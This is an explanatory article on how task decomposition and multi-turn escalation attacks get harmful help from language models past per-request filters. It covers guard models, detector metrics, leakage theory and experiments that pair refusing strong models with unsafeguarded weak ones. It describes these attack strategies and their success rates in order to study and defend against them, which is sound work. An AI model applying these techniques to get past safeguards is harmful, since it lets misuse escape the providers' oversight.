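# Task decomposition and multi-turn escalation attacks on language model safeguards

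## What safeguards look at when they judge a request

Task decomposition and multi-turn escalation both spread a harmful aim over several requests to get harmful help from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that run these models train them to refuse dangerous requests and add software that checks requests and responses. Much of that checking is per-request screening, which decides whether to answer based only on the current request or response, so it can miss a harmful aim that does not show in any single request.

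In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into subtasks that each look harmless, then combines the answers. Someone planning a surprise party does much the same when they order a cake from a bakery, rent a room from a hotel and ask a colleague to keep the guest of honour busy on Saturday afternoon. The baker could describe the whole order truthfully without knowing about the party.

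An escalation attack leads the model, over several turns of one conversation, to an output it would refuse if the user asked for it directly. Similarly, a child with a nine o'clock bedtime will not be allowed to stay up until midnight, but may get ten more minutes, and can reach midnight by asking eighteen times. Each request seems reasonable to a parent who compares it only with the last one.

### Turns, sessions and accounts

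A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Turns accumulate in the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response. On the twentieth turn, the model generates its answer from the nineteen earlier exchanges as well as the newest message. The largest windows of Anthropic's Claude models hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The same page says that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so an early remark can have little effect on the answer even if it is still in the window.

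A session is one conversation, from first message to last, with its own context window. Using a model does not change its weights, the numbers fixed in training, so nothing carries over from one session to the next unless other software copies it. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, so even within a session, a program calling Claude must resend the whole conversation with every new message. A test feature now lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation instead, but it expires five minutes after the last request.

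An account is the customer identity under which sessions run. It may cover one person's chats or all the traffic of an app with thousands of users. The provider can keep records by account, but the model that writes the answers does not normally receive them.

ChatGPT is the main exception. Since April 2025 its memory feature has drawn on all of a user's past conversations to personalise responses, though users can switch it off, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later safety feature, added because a conversation may look benign to a model without access to warning signs from an earlier one. A separate model writes short factual notes about those signs, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time. Switching off memory does not switch off such safety features, according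 to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. In May 2026 the notes covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

### The layers of protection

Refusal training is the layer inside the model. Developers train the model on examples of requests it should decline, including disguised ones. Whether it then refuses a request depends on everything in the context window, so this layer covers only one conversation. Its strength varies a good deal between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity tests using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

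Filters run outside the model. An input filter checks a request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the response before the user gets it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of AI safety in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, describes an input filter that returns a fixed refusal message as the most common arrangement. In its comparison, blocking made responses safer, but noticeably fewer prompts got a real answer. Two gentler methods did better overall. One added a cautionary instruction before the prompt and let the model answer, and the other rewrote harmful output.

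Safeguards often judge requests with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe guard models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard as language models that take a written policy as input and answer "safe" or "unsafe". Many guard models work only within their own list of harm categories, and the papers that introduce them report accuracy on single prompts and responses. Those scores don't measure how well a guard model detects harm that builds up over many messages.

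Designers can give a filter one message, a request with its response, or the whole conversation. A filter that receives the whole conversation is a conversation-level defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier system that scans the messages in every conversation. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes it to a slower model, which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. For some higher-risk uses, further classifiers track the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it generates text. If the activations look dangerous, the system pauses the response while a separate check decides whether to release it.

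A filter can do more than block a request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run at once, each for one type of harm. They can steer the model's reply by adding instructions to its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context window). On Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic reroutes flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

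Account enforcement covers the longest period of behaviour. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. The company looks for repeated attempts and a drift towards harmful outcomes. It may then add monitoring, apply stricter refusals, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI has also widened the context its monitoring systems use for accounts it rates as high-risk. A user-level, or stateful, defence is a safeguard that keeps a record of a user's requests across separate conversations.

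Providers cannot always tell who the user is. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can attach a safety identifier to each end user's traffic, and Anthropic also lets developers choose whether to pass on user IDs. If developers don't, the provider sees one account and cannot reliably tell its users apart.

A deeper weakness is that an account-level safeguard built on per-request flags misses whatever the per-request classifier misses. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues write that providers usually have classifiers score each interaction separately, then add up the flags into a violation rate for each user. Their example is a request to click a button on a website, which could be a routine test of the site or one of thousands of clicks in a scheme to defraud advertisers. The request looks the same in both cases, and if none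 of the clicks is flagged, the user's violation rate is zero.

In its system card, OpenAI treats a single response that gets past one layer of its safeguards against biological misuse as a limited concern. It hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps and would meet refusals, blocks and bans along the way. That seems reasonable for an attacker who keeps asking for things the policy forbids, but less so for one who asks only questions the policy allows. OpenAI acknowledges in the card's cybersecurity section that steps the rules allow individually can add up to a harmful operation when someone spreads them over several sessions, accounts or products.

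### What an output filter can and cannot catch

Escalation ends in an output that is itself forbidden, so an output filter could in principle recognise it without seeing the earlier turns. In *Crescendo*, which describes an escalation attack of that name, Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks except output filters. In some of their manual tests, the model produced the forbidden text and a filter then flagged it. How often this works depends on the filter's accuracy, which is an ordinary engineering problem.

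A decomposition attack may never produce a forbidden output. Pramod and colleagues define the attack as one in which the sub-requests together accomplish the harmful goal but none does so alone. The user can combine the answers on paper or in another program, where the provider can't see them. Even a filter that judged every individual response correctly would let them all through. To catch the attack, a defender has to link the requests and infer their purpose, and many honest people ask the same questions for other reasons.

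The distinction is less clear when the model works as an agent, using tools such as email or a web browser. If one agent carries out all the subtasks, the harmful act may happen during its run, and a monitor with access to the full record could find it.

OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts meant to get around refusal training and draw out harmful assistance. Escalation fits that definition, but a pure decomposition attack fits it badly because the model is allowed to answer each question. A high refusal rate on jailbreak tests, such as Astra's 91.5%, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model resists decomposition attacks.

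### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

Researchers usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which an attack obtains the harmful result. The two rates can differ greatly. When Russinovich and Salem ran an automated version of their attack against GPT-4 on fifty test tasks, the average success rate was 56.2%, but the attack succeeded on 49 of the tasks.

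Repetition explains gaps of this kind. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty tries. OpenAI accounts for this in its multi-turn tests of Astra by giving the attacker a set number of attempts and counting the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

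Detectors need other measures because they can both miss harmful conversations and flag harmless ones. Suppose a provider runs a detector on 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The numbers below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%, so a reviewer would find roughly six false alarms for every real case.

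Precision depends heavily on how common misuse is. On a test set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, the same detector would flag 80 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 94%. Research benchmarks are often balanced like this, unlike live traffic. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall. In the example, the detector's F1 would drop from 0.86 on the balanced set to 0.24 on the realistic one. They instead report recall with the false-positive rate capped at 10%. That standard is workable for comparing research systems, but a public service that interrupted one in ten harmless conversations would be hard to use.

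Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a request is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Anthropic blocks a range of requests as a precaution, most of them harmless, and calls this range a "safety margin". It made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives to reduce misses.

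AUC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on how rare misuse is, which makes it convenient for comparing systems. But it averages over every threshold, including many that no provider would choose, so two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

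All of these rates also depend on whether they are measured per message, per conversation or per account. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of fifty messages is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

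## Why harmless answers can add up to a harmful one

A more accurate filter would make fewer of these errors, but it wouldn't stop a decomposition attack, because each answer can be harmless by itself. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, set out the theory behind this. They describe a filter as a rule that handles one text at a time. The provider chooses a set *P* of permissible texts. The filter *f* passes a text *x* unchanged if it is in *P*, and otherwise replaces it with a permissible text *x′*, such as a refusal:

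*f*(*x*) = *x* if *x* ∈ *P*; otherwise *f*(*x*) = *x′*, where *x′* ∈ *P*

Even a filter that applied this rule perfectly would have a weakness. Suppose a forbidden text *w* consists of permissible parts *e*₁ to *e*ₙ arranged according to a structure *S*, so that *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ). Someone who knows *S* can ask for the parts separately and assemble *w* themselves, so the filter never receives *w*.

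Suppose the guest of honour at a surprise party is trying to find out where it is. The hotel, the bakery and a colleague have all promised not to reveal it. But the hotel will tell any caller that its function room is busy at four on Saturday, the bakery will tell any customer which streets its van will be in that afternoon, and the colleague will say whether to wear walking shoes. All three keep their promise. The guest supplies *S*, which here is knowledge of how parties work.

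Glukhov and colleagues called this method Mosaic Prompts and later a decomposition attack. They credit Isaac Asimov with an early version, in which several robots poison a person by each doing something that looks innocent. An input filter does not help much, because a question with a permissible answer is usually permissible too. The user can also ask each question in a fresh context window, so the filter has no access to the others.

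In the most extreme case, a filter that permits only two different replies still lets through one yes-or-no answer per question, and enough of these answers can encode any text. The attack works only if the model follows the encoding instructions without error, and an input filter might catch those instructions. A provider could rule out harmful combinations by limiting the service to a fixed list of approved questions and answers and checking every combination, but with 1,000 approved answers there would be more than eight trillion different sets of five to check.

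The paper also has two impossibility results about single texts. By Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the limits of computation, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permissible. Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and limited input and output lengths. They also prove that if a model can encode its output on request and the user can decode it, a filter that receives only the output cannot distinguish harmless text from encoded harmful text. This second result covers texts of limited length, but it assumes that the model carries out any encoding reliably, and it does not hold if the filter also receives the user's input.

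Other work has since looked for limits that apply to practical filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some models, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot reject every adversarial prompt. In Dutt's experiments in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), giving filters more computing power lowered the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero. Decomposition attacks do not depend on any of these limits.

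Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat filtering as a security problem rather than a machine learning problem. Machine learning researchers usually respond to harmful text that gets past a filter by training a better one, whereas security engineers expect some attacks to succeed and try to limit the damage, for example by monitoring users or controlling access. In the system Glukhov and colleagues sketch, every user, model, tool and file has a trust level, and a tool carries out instructions only from a user or model at its own level or higher. Such controls suit tools and private files better than they suit general knowledge. In *Position*, a 2024 revision of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that decomposition could remain hard to defend against.

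### Security adversaries and inferential adversaries

The 2023 argument shows that harmless parts can make a harmful whole, but it gives no way to measure how much each part contributes. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) supplied a measure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They began by distinguishing two kinds of attacker.

A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. For each question *q* there is a set *T* of forbidden outputs, and the adversary scores 1 if the model's answer is in *T* and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if the adversary scores 0 on every question. Jailbreaks and escalation attacks both fit this description.

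An inferential adversary wants to know something and doesn't mind which outputs the knowledge comes from. Its success is measured by how much the answers raise its belief in the forbidden conclusion. Suppose a guest of honour wants to find out whether a hotel is hosting their surprise party. A security adversary would try to get the receptionist to say "your party is here", while an inferential adversary would ask about parking, vegetarian menus and the closing time of the bar, and might end up knowing just as much.

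A defender can check a claim of security by reading outputs, because each output either belongs to *T* or doesn't. Inference is harder to check because what a reader learns from a sentence depends on what they already believed. Glukhov and colleagues write that robustness, meaning resistance to adversarial prompts, "provides a false sense of safety". That is a fair complaint about how people read jailbreak tests, but robustness is still worth having, because without it attackers wouldn't need decomposition.

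### How to measure a leak

For a question with one correct answer, the measure is

leakage = *p*_after × log(*p*_after / *p*_before)

where *p*_before is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before talking to the model, and *p*_after is the probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call it impermissible information leakage. The figures here use natural logarithms.

Suppose the guest thinks four venues are equally likely, so *p*_before is 0.25 for the right one. After a few innocent questions, the guest's belief in it rises to 0.70. The leakage is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.25), or about 0.72.

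The formula multiplies by the final belief because the logarithm alone, which statisticians call pointwise mutual information, depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm is 2.20 in both cases, even though the first attacker is now nearly certain and the second still has almost no idea. Multiplying by the final belief gives leakages of about 1.98 and 0.02. Counting right and wrong guesses would be cruder still, because it would ignore any change in confidence that left the attacker's best guess the same.

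Leakage can be at most −ln(*p*_before), which it reaches when the guest becomes certain of the right venue. This maximum is 1.39 for the guest with four venues and 0.05 for one who was already 95% sure. Leakage is negative if the answers mislead the guest and lower their belief in the right venue.

In the experiment that accompanied the theory, a small model questioned a larger one about multiple-choice problems, so the researchers could read the small model's beliefs directly from the probabilities it gave to the options. Most harmful questions have no list of options and may have thousands of correct answers, such as every working version of a program. The general definition adds up the leakage over all the forbidden answers.

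Models also give different responses to the same question, and a defence may add more randomness. Expected leakage is therefore the average leakage over the possible responses, weighted by their probabilities. It resembles mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, except that mutual information counts changes of belief about every answer. If the guest becomes convinced that the party is at the wrong restaurant, that counts as a large gain in mutual information, even though the hosts have lost nothing.

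Glukhov and colleagues use this to define safety in terms of a standard they call information censorship. A defence meets the standard if expected leakage is at most ε for every possible set of *k* questions and every attacker in a specified group, whose members start with different beliefs. The standard is demanding because the defence has to work against the most revealing questions that the best-placed attacker could ask.

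### How leaks add up

Nobody can check every set of *k* questions, so Glukhov and colleagues limit the leakage of each answer to ε and ask what that implies for the total. Their composition theorem gives this bound:

total expected leakage ≤ *k*ε + *D*

The dependence term *D* measures how much the answers still depend on one another once the true answer to the harmful question is fixed. If the true answer determines every other answer, or if the other answers vary independently given it, *D* is zero and the bound is *k*ε. The theorem covers defences that have no record of earlier answers, because an attacker can put each question in a separate context window.

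With ε at 0.01, ten answers may leak only 0.1 in total, but a hundred may leak 1.0, as much as a guest learns when their belief goes from 0.25 to about 0.83. A limit that looks strict for a single answer can therefore be loose for someone who asks many questions. In a related result from the attacker's side, *Bits Leaked per Query* shows that the minimum number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information each query leaks.

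But the proof of the composition theorem has a gap. Its last step uses a property of ordinary mutual information that can fail when the sum covers only the forbidden answers. Suppose the party is equally likely to be at a hotel, at a restaurant or on a houseboat, and "the hotel" is the only conclusion the hosts want to prevent. The guest asks whether the venue is on dry land, which is true of the hotel and the restaurant, and whether people can sleep there, which is true of the hotel and the houseboat.

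A yes to either question alone raises the guest's belief that the venue is the hotel from one third to one half, a leak of 0.20. A no rules out the hotel and leaks nothing. The answer to each question is yes two times in three, so each leaks about 0.14 on average. Two yeses make the guest certain, a leak of 1.10. This happens one time in three, so the pair leaks about 0.37 on average, while the separate leaks add up to only 0.27. The dependence term is zero because the venue determines both answers, so the theorem would limit the pair's average leak to 0.27, which is lower than the actual figure.

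So *k*ε is not a safe ceiling in general. In this example, the answers together leak more than the sum of what each leaks separately. The ceiling does hold if every possible answer counts as forbidden, because the measure is then ordinary mutual information. The mistake makes the defence look stronger than it is, and correcting it would strengthen the paper's broader point that harmless answers can add up.

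### What a guarantee would cost

To show what a defence of this kind might look like, Glukhov and colleagues describe a randomised-response mechanism. They adapted it from a survey method, which uses chance to hide what any one person has answered to a sensitive question. Here the mechanism passes on the model's real answer with probability *t*, and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. The probability is

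*t* = ε / (largest expected leakage that any single question could cause)

with a maximum of 1. If the most revealing question leaks less than ε, the model can answer everything.

Suppose a provider wants ten independent answers to leak no more than 0.1 in total, and the leaks add up. Each answer may then leak 0.01 on average. If one real answer could leak 0.72, like the guest's, *t* is 0.01/0.72, or about 1.4%. A user who asked ten questions would have an 87% chance of getting no answers. The next table repeats the calculation for other attackers under the same limit.

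| Belief before | Belief after | Leakage of one real answer | Share of questions the mechanism may answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.98 | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 11% |

If an empty reply is worth nothing to honest users, the value they get from the model also falls to 1.4% of what it was. The mechanism answers every question at the rate set for the most revealing one, so someone who asks about cake icing gets an answer no more often than someone who asks about the venue. A provider could use the mechanism only on sensitive subjects, but it would need a classifier to identify them, and an attacker's questions may not look sensitive.

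However, this protection holds only on average. About one question in seventy gets its full answer, so a lucky guest learns everything in it. A guest who ignored the limit of ten and asked fifty times would have an even chance of getting a full answer. The provider therefore has to enforce the limit, which is hard without knowing who is asking.

A cleverer mechanism might waste less, and a further theorem limits how much better it could do. It assumes that honest users also come to the model for information. For any defence that limits leakage to ε per answer, the amount that an honest user can learn from one answer is at most

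ε + *H* + *I*

*H* is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest user's question if the answer to the harmful question were known. *I* is how much an attacker would learn about permissible conclusions from the model's answer. The bound holds for every harmful question and every attacker in the group, so the smallest value of *H* + *I* applies.

Suppose a caterer needs the address of the party to deliver the food. The caterer and the guest want the same fact, so *H* is zero, and any defence that keeps the address from the guest also keeps it from the caterer. A baker who asks how long icing takes to set wants something the address wouldn't reveal, so *H* is large and the theorem barely restricts the answer. The remaining term, *I*, grows when answers make an attacker more confident of something permissible, such as the wrong venue, but misleading people isn't usually useful.

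*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, moved the randomised mechanism to an appendix and kept this general theorem in the main text. That emphasis seems right, because no company would run a service that ignored nearly all its customers, whereas a conflict between caterers and guests can arise under any defence. The gap in the composition proof also doesn't affect the general theorem, which concerns a single answer.

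### The parallel with data privacy

Researchers in data privacy met a version of this problem decades earlier. Hospitals and companies used to release records with the names removed, assuming that nobody could then tell whose they were. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that gender, date of birth and postal code together are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States, although none of the three does so alone. She used such details to find the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later identified people in a set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names, by comparing it with ratings on IMDb.

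Removing names from a dataset is much like screening requests one at a time, because both catch items that are revealing by themselves but miss those that are revealing only in combination. Adding noise alone did not solve the problem either. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that an attacker can reconstruct most of a database if it answers enough statistical questions with too little noise.

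Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork set out in 2006, limits what all the answers reveal together. The database adds enough random noise to each answer that any output is almost as likely without a given person's record as with it. The ratio of the two probabilities can be at most *e*^ε. These ratios multiply across answers, so the limit for *k* answers is *e*^(*k*ε). With ε at 0.01, ten answers can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most about 10.5%. The owner of the data can set a limit on the total ε and stop answering when it is reached.

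Glukhov and colleagues hope that AI safety will make the same change, from deleting revealing items to setting a budget for what items reveal in combination. The method of adding up disclosures does carry over, with the correction above, but noise harms a chatbot's usefulness more than a statistic's. Statistics rarely depend on one person. The average height of 10,000 people hardly changes if one of them drops out, so noise that hides any individual can leave the average almost intact. But the user of a language model often wants the very fact the provider wants to hide, and noise that spoils it for an attacker also spoils it for a student. A budget that would work for a census therefore leads to a chatbot that answers only 1.4% of questions.

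The privacy guarantee is also stronger because it limits every output, whatever the attacker already knows. Expected leakage is an average over outputs and covers only the attackers in the specified group. A census office also knows which database it is protecting, but an AI provider would need a separate budget for each harmful question someone might be trying to answer, and it has no complete list of these questions.

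### How far the argument holds

Glukhov and colleagues concede that they study worst cases. In the revised version of their 2023 paper, they say that the undecidability result concerns edge cases, which attackers may not be able to find reliably, and that demanding verifiability may be "overly conservative". They don't extend this to decomposition, which they think attackers could use reliably. They also accept that AI safety researchers may settle for evidence that a defence usually works. If so, the 1.4% figure matters much less. A provider that wanted to lower the risk without proving a bound on it could refuse the most revealing questions and answer the rest, and none of the theorems implies that this would be useless.

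A bigger practical difficulty is that the provider does not know what an attacker already believes. An answer that makes someone certain leaks 4.6 if they started at 1% and 0.1 if they started at 90%. With the budget of 0.1 over ten answers, the mechanism could answer about 0.2% of the first person's questions and 9.5% of the second's, yet both may type the same words. To be safe against both, the provider has to use the lower rate. If the possible attackers include complete novices, the mechanism can answer almost no questions. Researchers can use leakage to compare attacks in a laboratory, where they can inspect the attacker's beliefs, but no provider could calculate it for live traffic.

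The measure also uses the attacker's belief before asking the model as its baseline, without accounting for what the attacker could have found elsewhere. Suppose an hour with a search engine would have raised the guest's belief from 0.25 to 0.65, and the model raises it to 0.70. The formula gives a leakage of 0.72, but the model's contribution beyond the search is only 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.65), or about 0.05. Freely available facts therefore add little risk when they come from the model, even if the measured leakage is large. This objection is weaker when the attacker needs the model to work out which of a thousand available facts matter.

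Attackers also need some knowledge of their own. Glukhov and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the user has to know the structure *S* and which parts to ask for. Any model will supply the letters of the alphabet, which in principle make up every forbidden text, but nobody can put them in the right order without already knowing the text. In some cases the model might supply the structure too. Glukhov and colleagues also found purely factual questions in their tests that probably had no good decomposition, since no amount of reasoning leads to the answer. With a stranger's telephone number, for example, an attacker either gets it or doesn't, so an ordinary filter has a fair chance of catching it.

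Treating help as information also overlooks the work a model saves people, because the theorems assume an ideal reasoner, who draws every possible conclusion from what they know. A printed sudoku already determines its solution, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from seeing the solution and the leakage would be zero, but a real person might save an hour. People often want a model to do work they could specify exactly but lack the time or skill to do, such as writing a program, and a limit on leakage could allow all of it. Misuse uplift avoids this problem because it counts the tasks an attacker completes rather than what the attacker believes.

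The central claim holds despite these objections because it doesn't depend on worst cases or on any particular way of measuring harm. It assumes only that some sets of individually harmless answers are harmful together and that an attacker can combine them. When both are true, checking answers one at a time cannot show that a set of them is safe, however accurate each check is.

The paper's claim that proper defences will "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users" is too broad. The trade-off between safety and usefulness exists when an honest user and an attacker need the same fact and the provider treats them alike. It need not arise for the many questions that have no bearing on a dangerous one, or when the provider can tell the two people apart. For example, hotel staff who know who is calling can give the address of a surprise party to the caterer and withhold it from the guest of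 honour.

The composition theorem likewise assumes a defence with no record of earlier answers. A provider that keeps a record can count the questions that bear on a dangerous subject and stop answering at the tenth. The user monitoring that Glukhov and colleagues recommended in 2023 would allow this, provided that the provider can link the accounts the attacker uses.

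## Splitting a task across queries and models

Such a record is worth keeping only if decomposition attacks work in practice. In these attacks, the attacker divides a harmful task into parts, asks a model about the parts, and combines the answers. A person can do the dividing and combining by hand, but researchers usually have a second language model do both so that they can run hundreds of attacks and count the successes.

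The attack can fail at any stage. A question may reveal its purpose and draw a refusal, or the questions may leave out something the task needs. Even if every answer is correct, the attacker may be unable to combine them. People who need help with a task tend to be bad at planning it, so they may not be able to divide it sensibly. Most of the experiments therefore give the planning to a model that does the task badly or not at all on its own.

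### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Two early studies date from 2024 and used models that are now outdated. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models, which could do a harmful task but refuse, with weak models, which don't refuse but do the task badly. Weak models are usually open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them privately and remove their safety training. Many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones, so the attacker sends the hard parts to the strong model and the harmful parts to the weak one.

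Suppose a best man wants an elegant wedding speech with one joke that every professional speechwriter would refuse to write because it is too crude. He can commission the speech without mentioning the joke, then ask a friend who could never have written the speech to add the joke.

In the main test, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Jones and colleagues used 300 cases, made up of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. The strong model wrote an ordinary program and the weak model added the flaw. The table shows the success rate with Claude 3 Opus as the strong model.

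| Weak model | Weak model alone, one request | Weak model alone, both steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero by itself because it nearly always refused. The column for both steps is a control, in which the weak model wrote the program and then added the flaw. Splitting the task without a second model barely changed the score for Llama 2 70B and lowered the scores for the two models from Mistral, so the gains came from adding the second model.

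Jones and colleagues concluded that the risk grows as either model improves. Their evidence is stronger for the weak model, where replacing Llama 2 13B with 70B raised success with Opus from 4% to 43%. When the stronger model varied instead, Llama 2 70B scored 39.0% with Claude 3 Haiku, 39.3% with Sonnet and 42.7% with Opus, and differences that small could be chance. Larger weak models also did not always do better or gain more from Opus. Llama 2 7B did better than 13B, and Mixtral gained only 6 points from Opus, while the smaller Mistral 7B gained 25.

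GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. The study produced about 12,000 outputs, too many to pay experts to check, and some of the researchers found the code hard to assess without a model's help. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote the problems. The exact percentages therefore deserve limited trust, although the judging errors would have to be very one-sided to explain the gap between 3% and 43%.

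A second experiment avoided the problem because the researchers labelled the results themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which system had made them. They paired DALL-E 3, an image generator that refuses to depict nudity, with an older one that doesn't refuse but produces poor images. For nude figures in improbable settings, neither system alone succeeded more than 2% of the time, but together they succeeded 30% of the time.

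Both of these tests relied on a person to split the task. Jones and colleagues also tried leaving that to the weak model. It made up harmless tasks related to the harmful one, collected the strong model's solutions and used them as worked examples. This raised Mixtral's success rate on 130 hacking tasks from 10.8% to 21.5%. The gain was smaller than in the other two tests, but an attacker could get it without understanding the task.

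### Decomposition against a jailbreak

The other 2024 experiment, by Glukhov and colleagues, compared decomposition with a jailbreak. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They kept only the biology and chemistry questions that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. The same guard model then screened all of the strong model's inputs and outputs.

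A small model played the attacker, asking subquestions in one condition and using PAIR in the other. PAIR is a jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model answers it. The next table gives the average leakage (the attacker's gain in confidence in the right answer) and the average number of guard model flags per attack of about six exchanges.

| Small model and attack | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags, biology | Flags, chemistry |
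|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

With natural logarithms, a leakage of 0.95 corresponds to an attacker's belief in the right answer rising from 25% to about 81%. Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. It also triggered fewer flags. At 0.03 flags per attack, a provider monitoring flagged requests would get about one warning for every 33 attacks.

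Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR did worse because it had two conflicting goals, disguising the question well enough to pass the filter and keeping it clear enough to get an answer to that exact question. A subquestion doesn't need to be disguised, and each reply adds a little information. The researchers had also kept only questions that the filter was known to flag. This fairly represents a provider that blocks such questions, but it put PAIR at a disadvantage because PAIR has to ask the whole question.

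### Questions that are hard, refused and answerable

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) later reported a bigger problem with WMDP in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing, so an attacker would have no need to decompose them. They criticize the example tasks from Jones and colleagues for a similar reason, since newer models such as GPT-4o did not refuse those either.

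Brown and colleagues wanted to measure misuse uplift, which they define for a set of harmful tasks as

uplift = *r*_attack − *r*_weak

Here *r*_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. An attack with a 50% success rate has an uplift of 20 percentage points if the weak model alone completes 30% of the tasks, and no uplift if it completes 50%.

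A test of uplift needs questions with three properties. They must be too hard for the weak model, or there is nothing to gain. The strong model must refuse them, or the attacker could ask it directly. A strong model without safeguards must be able to answer them, or an attack could fail because the model lacks the knowledge, and the failure would be wrongly credited to its safeguards.

Few questions pass all three tests. Brown and colleagues generated several thousand candidate questions about biology and kept 4,042 on which three capable models agreed about the answer. Claude refused 1,227 of those, and the weak models got only 50 of the refused questions wrong in at least four of five runs. If the weak models had been guessing among four options, about 63% of the refused questions would have passed this last test, but only about 4% did. The weak models could therefore already answer many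 of the questions that Claude refused, and refusing those questions protected very little.

The researchers ran several attacks on the 50 questions, with Qwen2.5-7B as the weak model and at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. They used two forms of decomposition, and for the second they trained a version of Qwen to divide questions better. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. Crescendo is the escalation attack by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan. The column before it shows the best result from three single-turn jailbreaks.

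| Strong model | Asked directly | Best single-turn jailbreak | Crescendo | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 13.0% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
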